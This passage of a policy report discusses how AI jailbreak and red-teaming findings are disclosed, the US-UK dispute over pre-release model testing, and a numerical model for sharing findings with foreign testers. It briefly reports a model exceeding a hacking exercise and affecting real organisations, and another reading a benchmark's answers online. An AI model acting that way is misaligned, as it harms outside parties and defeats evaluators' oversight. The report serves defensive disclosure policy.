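The draft does not cover biological misuse, where reporting is less open. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which draws on testers' own experience, contrasts Anthropic's tightly restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear bypasses with its more open channel for hacking. It attributes the difference to outside pressure after the June order rather than to the severity of the risks. The testers also had to use personal contacts to reach the right teams at AI companies, which most researchers cannot do. Some extra secrecy is justified in biology because a leaked bypass could do more lasting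 harm, but that is no reason to make it hard to find the right team to report to.

By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on the 10th that the Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the software industry's usual score for the severity of a vulnerability. The proposed criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, much like those in Anthropic's draft. Five months after the dispute that prompted it, the system was still an industry proposal, and governments would have to accept it before it could prevent another disagreement like the one over Fable.

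### American agencies first

When the June restrictions ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant bypasses, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. These promises did not cover allied governments. Until September, Britain's AI Security Institute had usually tested Anthropic's new models before release.

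That changed with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the institute, although similar American organisations had received access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad.

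On 24 September Politico reported a possible explanation. The newspaper said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) relays the report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on computer security.

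A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same reason. The official also told Politico that this had been American policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But the institute tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless American agencies had always gone first and finished in time for the British to follow.

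Accounts also differ on how much choice the companies had. Politico described a request that Anthropic appeared to have complied with. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order that led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. A company can legally refuse a request, but Anthropic had lost its two best models to an export order three months earlier and may not have thought refusing was worth the risk.

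### The British response

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the Anthropic model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately to change this, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded. According to Butcher's account of the report, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

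The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report on the Telegraph's article, notes that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. The public evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than that for the original request, which a British official had confirmed. The reversal is the latest reported change, and in early December developers appeared free to give the institute early access again. They are not required to, because British testing depends on voluntary agreements.

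Britain also turned to measures it could control. Narayan planned to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules for reporting AI-related breaches at companies that run critical national infrastructure. These reports would help the government respond to an attack, but they arrive after the harm has begun, while testing a model before release can give earlier warning.

### What British testing could have added

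Other models besides Mythos 5.1 were affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. British testers could still examine these models after the reversal in October, but any fault they found would already have been available to attackers for weeks.

The restriction took almost nothing away from attackers. They could use Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models from the day of release, like any other customer. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved organisations, and giving British government testers access would not have made it public. The request could have helped only by reducing the number of people who might leak something and by giving American agencies time to repair their own systems before anyone else knew what the models could do to those systems.

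The argument for that second benefit has some merit, because a model that finds vulnerabilities may find them in American government software, and a tester from an allied country would then learn of them too. But British hospitals and power companies also run software that the same models can attack. The American request was milder than China's 48-hour reporting rule, because it delayed access to models and did not demand unpublished flaws. Both, however, gave one government a private head start.

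A British evaluation of Mythos 5 shows what an allied tester can find. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, about 21 per cent, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic investigated further. The evaluation produced information about the model's behaviour that every government considering its use would want, although it did not test what the institute would have caught before launch, because Anthropic had already released the model to selected partners.

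Cautious officials can also cite the same incident. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off, so its own test caused the harm. Its standard hacking tests no longer include internet access. All governments should require safe test conditions, because an American laboratory that left its tests connected to the internet could cause the same harm as a British one.

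Excluding the institute does little to stop theft either, because testers can send requests to a hosted model without having a copy of its files. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, protecting the companies' own computers is more urgent.

### The American testing framework

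If American agencies test first, their allies need to know what those tests cover. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Unless the government publishes the test design, British testers cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy, and they may spend scarce time before a release repeating American work.

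As in biological testing, the tasks and the most effective elicitation methods should mostly stay secret, and some tasks might also reveal weaknesses in real systems. But an attacker would gain little from learning which kinds of hacking the agencies test, how many hours they spend, or what result would lead them to ask for a delay. Withholding these details from the public would mainly make the results harder to check, and withholding them from the British institute would also make it harder for the two governments to divide the work.

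## Redaction, tiered access and delay weighed against coverage

Redaction failed for the H5N1 papers because nobody could get the missing methods to the health officials who needed them. It worked for the DNA-screening study because suppliers could install the fix without seeing the hazardous data. A restriction greatly hinders defenders only when they need the restricted material to act. AI also differs from virology in four ways that affect how these lessons apply to red-teaming.

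### How AI differs from virology

Once a paper shows how to make a virus more dangerous, defenders need a vaccine or a drug, which may take years to develop or never arrive. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote in 2020. The developer of a hosted AI model, by contrast, can change it for every user at once. Anthropic took less than three weeks to build a filter against the bypass in Amazon's report. Two professional model testers write in AI Frontiers that companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it. Google thinks that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but the two testers answer that some methods let a defender block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. The case for publishing is stronger when a developer can fix the flaw quickly, provided the tester waits for the fix. Restricting the findings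 makes more sense for open-weight models, because the copies people have already downloaded stay vulnerable however long the tester waits.

A method of bypassing one AI model's safeguards may also work on many others. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws "universal". Other researchers use the same word for a bypass that unlocks many kinds of harmful help from a single model, so readers of red-teaming reports need to check which meaning applies. Findings in virology can carry over too, and the mousepox result worried people because something similar might work on smallpox. But finding out would take dangerous experiments with smallpox, whereas an attacker can try one bypass on several chatbots in an afternoon. This difference favours sharing findings among developers, who all need the warning, and withholding them from everyone else until the slowest developer has fixed the flaw.

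Attackers can test ideas about AI quickly and with little equipment. The H5N1 teams needed ferrets and secure laboratories, but someone with an idea for a bypass can type it in and read the answer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found broad bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. If bypasses are this easy to find, attackers will rediscover many of them, which favours openness. Quick testing also helps defenders, because a foreign institute can check a claim about a hosted model almost immediately, whereas the CDC waited at least two years for the botulinum strain.

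But redaction protects less when tests are easy to run, since an attacker who reads a redacted report can fill the gaps by trial and error. Hints about where to search make this easier. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared a random search for bypasses with one guided by experts. In the two models that proved vulnerable, the guided search found roughly ten times as many broad bypasses. Testers can describe a single repaired bypass fairly freely, but they should be more careful with the expert guidance that leads to new ones.

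An attacker can use hacking code from a bypass at once, but must obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work before biological advice can cause harm. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western scientific publications. The group equipped a basic laboratory, but its plan to spread anthrax on a large scale failed. The need for skill favours openness, because most people who read a leaked biological finding could not act on it.

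The skill needed to use a dangerous finding offers some protection, but that protection may be shrinking. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, point out that AI models trained on biological data are meant to speed up laboratory work or replace it with computation. Scientists can also pay for remote laboratories where machines do part of the work. Most of the dangerous abilities listed in the paper were still under development, and Pannu and colleagues found few studies of how much such tools help. Still, nobody can withdraw a published finding once it becomes easier to use, so testers should ask who could use it in a few years as well as now.

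### When another partner is worth the risk

A testing institute that has a sensitive finding must decide how many foreign partners should receive it. More partners can test more languages, threats and kinds of attack, but each might leak the finding. In a simple model, sharing with n partners pays when

G(1 − (1 − c)^n) > H(1 − r)(1 − (1 − q)^n).

The left side is the expected gain in coverage, and the right side is the expected loss from leaks. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

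| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Value of closing the whole testing gap | 40 |
| c | Share of the remaining gap that each partner closes | 5% |
| H | Harm if the finding leaks to attackers who would not otherwise have it | 100 |
| r | Chance that attackers rediscover the finding anyway | 60% or 0 |
| q | Chance that any one partner leaks it | 2% |
| n | Number of partners | 10 |

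The first partner leaves 95 per cent of the gap open, the second leaves 95 per cent of that, and so on. Ten partners therefore produce a gain of

40 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 16.1.

The chance that at least one of them leaks the finding is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. It grows with the number of partners in the same way as the chance of a harmful release under the unilateralist's curse. If attackers have a 60 per cent chance of rediscovering the finding, the expected loss is

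100 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 7.3,

so sharing pays. If they would never rediscover it, the loss is about 18.3 and the institute should keep the finding to itself or restrict it in some way. The two sides balance when r is about 12 per cent.

The inequality compares ten partners with none, so it does not give the best number of partners. When r is 60 per cent, the balance improves up to the thirtieth partner and then gets worse, because by then most of the gap has closed but each new partner still adds a risk of leaks. When r is zero, the first partner breaks even and every later one makes things worse. An institute should therefore ask what each additional partner contributes, even if the group as a whole is worthwhile.

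Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but there is some evidence about each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are mostly in English. Closing this testing gap takes native speakers who are also experts in the dangerous subject, and they are scarce. Local knowledge also matters because, as the Forum notes, an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere may give real help to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

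An additional team contributes more if it works differently from the others. FAR.AI's method found no broad bypass in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British institute's experts had found one, which produced forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, so the results do not prove that either team missed something. Still, they show why one team's failure to find a bypass is weak evidence that none exists.

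The leak risk, q, includes leaks through people and companies the partner hires. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translators, machine-translation services and platforms for marking answers may never have had a security check for handling hazardous material. A partner chosen for its languages may therefore have a higher leak risk than one that tests in English, although it probably contributes more.

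For r, the two main software studies found rediscovery rates from under 1 per cent in 90 days to about 13 per cent overall. A rate of 60 per cent is plausible only for something much easier to find than the flaws in those studies, such as a simple bypass of a popular chatbot. A specialist elicitation method probably has a rate nearer the bottom of the range, where unrestricted sharing with ten partners does more harm than good in this example.

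### How delay, redaction and vetting change the result

The next table shows how each restriction changes the result when r is zero. Its numbers are also invented, and the balance is calculated before rounding.

| Arrangement for ten partners | What changes | Gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | – | 16.1 | 18.3 | −2.2 |
| Delay until a hosted model is repaired | H falls to 20, G to 30 | 12.0 | 3.7 | +8.4 |
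| The same delay for an open-weight model | G falls to 30 | 12.0 | 18.3 | −6.3 |
| Redaction of the most hazardous details | H falls to 30, G to 25 | 10.0 | 5.5 | +4.5 |
| Vetting of partners | q falls to 0.5% | 16.1 | 4.9 | +11.2 |

Repairing a model during a delay lowers H, because a bypass that leaks afterwards no longer works on the repaired model. H does not fall to zero, since the repair may be incomplete and other models may have the same weakness. The delay also lowers G, because partners start later and their own countries' models go untested in the meantime. For an open-weight model, the delay lowers G without lowering H, unless somebody uses the time to strengthen a defence outside the model.

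Redaction lowers both the benefit of sharing (G) and the harm (H). In the example, it removes 70 per cent of the harm but less than 40 per cent of the benefit, enough to turn a loss into a gain. Removing the H5N1 methods would have lowered G a great deal, much more than removing the hazardous protein variants did.

Redaction can also be a mistake when rediscovery is likely. If r is 60 per cent, sharing the full finding leaves a balance of 8.7, while sharing the redacted version leaves 7.8. Attackers would probably have found the details anyway, so redaction mostly keeps them from the institute's partners.

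Vetting lowers q by excluding careless or hostile recipients and by requiring the others to protect the material. It does best in the table only because the example assumes that all ten partners pass. If half fail, the gain drops to 9.0, the loss to 2.5 and the balance to 6.6, which is still better than sharing with all ten unvetted. But if the check favours institutions similar to the one running it, those that pass may also test in similar ways, which would lower c too.

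AI companies already have a small vetted group for sharing findings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed an agreement to exchange information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the first trial: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. Without this limit, a recipient could keep a finding secret but use it to build a more capable product, a risk that q does not measure.

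The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged whole collections of bypasses and used the information to make their models safer. It gives no figures, and the testers writing in AI Frontiers want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the arrangement. All six companies are American or American-owned, so the group is probably better at spreading fixes among the largest developers than at closing gaps in language and local knowledge. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and open channels to governments. Governments would bring more of the missing knowledge, but some also have hacking units that could use a bypass.

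### What the model leaves out

The formula treats leaks as independent, but several partners may use the same translation service or store their files with the same company. Sharing a supplier does not necessarily make a leak of any single finding more likely. If ten partners each have a 2 per cent risk and all of it comes from one shared supplier, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the risks were independent. But one break-in at the supplier exposes every finding the partners have exchanged. A shared store is also a more attractive target, so its risk may be well above 2 per cent.

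The model may also overstate coverage. In the model, each partner closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap, but if ten institutes use the same methods, the tenth might close almost none of it while adding as much leak risk as the first.

Loss of trust could matter more than a single leak. The Frontier Model Forum says that the value of sharing falls quickly if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. A leak that embarrasses one company may stop it from reporting its next ten findings, but the formula includes only the harm from the leak itself. Refusing to share also damages trust, as the WHO found when Indonesia stopped sending virus samples because it saw too little in return. An institute that withholds every difficult finding may therefore receive fewer findings from abroad.

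A single value of r hides differences between attackers. Suppose that half the possible harm comes from experts, who would rediscover the finding 90 per cent of the time, and half from amateurs, who would do so 10 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, but amateurs account for nine-tenths of the expected loss, so a restriction that stops only amateurs would remove most of it. This matters for simple bypasses because some violent groups teach them to their members. AI Frontiers cites a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, trains people in bypass techniques to get help with weapons. Secrecy can keep new techniques from the group's instructors for a while, although it cannot remove those the group already has.

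H is the largest uncertainty. With r at 60 per cent, sharing with ten partners stops being worthwhile once H exceeds about 219, a little more than twice the invented value. Experts' estimates of H for a biological finding could easily differ by more than that. RAND's framework avoids false precision by rating both probability and impact on a five-point scale and sorting research into four risk groups. An institute could use similar bands for G, H, r and q and check whether its decision changes when one of them moves up or down a step. If it does, the institute can start with a few partners and add others later, because it cannot take back a finding once it has shared it.

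The law may determine the number of partners before any calculation begins. Questions about weapons can fall under American export rules, and according to the Forum's brief on languages, similar rules elsewhere may also restrict who can see them. A translator abroad might then need legal clearance to read a question she is best placed to correct.

### Restrictions for the five layers

One sharing decision for a whole red-teaming report would be either too strict for its headline result or too loose for its most dangerous details, so the following table gives a default for each layer of the report. Specific weaknesses have two rows because those shared by many models need a different arrangement.

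| Layer | Suitable audience | Restriction | Condition for wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Everyone | Short delay if it points to an unrepaired weakness | Repair, or a date set in advance |
| Test design | Everyone | Redaction of details about a particular threat | An outside reviewer finds that the details add little to public knowledge |
| Test questions | Everyone for a harmless example; developers and institutes running the test for the rest | Tiered access, if possible on the holder's computers | Harmless questions once the test is retired; no automatic release for hazardous answers |
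| Elicitation method | Everyone for general techniques and hours spent; institutes running the same test for exact methods | Tiered access | The method is common knowledge, or a yearly review finds that it adds little |
| Specific weakness in one hosted model | The developer and testers who can check the repair | Delay | The finder confirms the repair; after about 90 days without one, only the weakness's existence becomes public |
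| Specific weakness shared by many models | Every affected developer on the same day | Delay, then redaction if the weakness gives help with weapons | Developers have repaired the widely used models, or another defence has made the weakness much less useful |

A test's result can change these starting points. For example, the Frontier Model Forum would normally publish the branch of biology that a test covered, but accepts that a worrying result may be a reason to keep the exact branch private.

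For test questions, the Forum recommends publishing one example with hazardous information, such as the name of a virus, removed. This lets outside biologists judge the type and difficulty of the test without seeing its answer key. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, does something similar in an early version of its test of safeguard bypasses, explaining the method but keeping the attacks secret. It also hides which results belong to which model, so buyers cannot use the results to choose a safer model. Hiding the models' identities is reasonable for a trial version with known errors, but it would be a major drawback in a finished test.

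Running the test on the holder's own computers protects the questions from the models as well as from people. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test in which the Chinese model Kimi reached a public website, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answers instead of solving the task. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the questions private. A reliable version could let the institute test a foreign developer's model without showing the developer the questions or needing a copy of the model.

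### Elicitation methods

Readers need some account of elicitation to interpret a low score, but developers have not explained it well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three reports were weak on example questions and elicitation conditions, though they were among the most detailed of their time.

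The numerical model supports the table's separate treatment of general techniques and exact methods. Any team that builds advanced AI has to learn general techniques, such as giving a model tools, so r is high and secrecy mainly handicaps smaller institutes. An exact method for getting a model to reveal knowledge about dangerous pathogens has a low r and a high H. Few institutes run such tests, so sharing the method only with them loses little coverage.

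An institute outside that small group might test a model without the best method, get a falsely low score and advise its government that the model is safe. A partner that has the method could run the test for the institute and send back the score, but the institute would then have to trust the partner's work.

Cryptography can make redacted findings easier to check later. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, has a public set of material with the dangerous details removed and a restricted set for affected companies and reviewers. The researchers could also give those recipients a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. Any change to the files would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the files from a suitably designed code.

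An institute could publish a code of this kind beside a test score. If it released the method three years later, anyone could use the code to confirm that the method was the same one. The code would not show whether the method was good, so a second institute should read the method at the time of the test and state publicly whether the effort was adequate. The yearly review in the table is needed because elicitation methods become outdated quickly.

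### Weaknesses shared by many models

If each developer has a 2 per cent risk of leaking a shared weakness, telling eight of them produces about a 15 per cent chance of at least one leak. This figure overstates the danger, because every developer that repairs its model reduces the harm a leak could do. Telling only the most careful developers would not protect the public much, because an attacker blocked by one model can move to another of similar ability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

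Confidentiality agreements can keep testers from warning other developers. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's reward programme for bypasses involving biological and similar weapons forbids participants from disclosing bypasses, even repaired ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's programme also keeps all findings confidential, and neither programme makes clear whether a tester may warn a second company. Anthropic's newer channel for bypasses involving hacking explicitly allows this. Biological programmes could also let testers warn other developers that need the repair, while still forbidding publication.

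AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearing house that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited period of secrecy, and publish how long each model took to repair. Software has had a coordination centre of this kind since 1988. The clearing house could reduce the damage from a leak by sending each developer only the type of weakness and a few examples, and keeping the full collection to itself. If the two testers are right that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of bypasses, developers would lose little from this redaction. A developer that needed more examples could ask for them.

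The secrecy period should not depend on every developer's agreement. Rich Barton-Cooper, one of the two testers, reported a broad bypass to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. If every developer had to finish before publication, one unresponsive company could keep the others' users uninformed indefinitely. A deadline of about 90 days, with an extension for developers that can show progress, would prevent this.

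What becomes public at the deadline should depend on the possible harm. If the weakness produces only insults, the finder can publish the method. If it gives help with weapons and a widely used model is still vulnerable, the clearing house should publish the type of harm and the names of the developers that have fixed the weakness, but not the method. Attackers will be able to infer the names of some developers that have not fixed it. This risk is acceptable for hosted models, because a developer can block the whole subject the same day while it works on a narrower fix.

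A 90-day disclosure deadline cannot speed up the repair of existing copies of an open-weight model. The clearing house should therefore restrict access to a method that elicits help with weapons until the method is already circulating widely or a defence such as DNA-order screening has made that help much less useful. It can still warn hospitals, companies and governments that run the model, since they can add their own filters or switch models.
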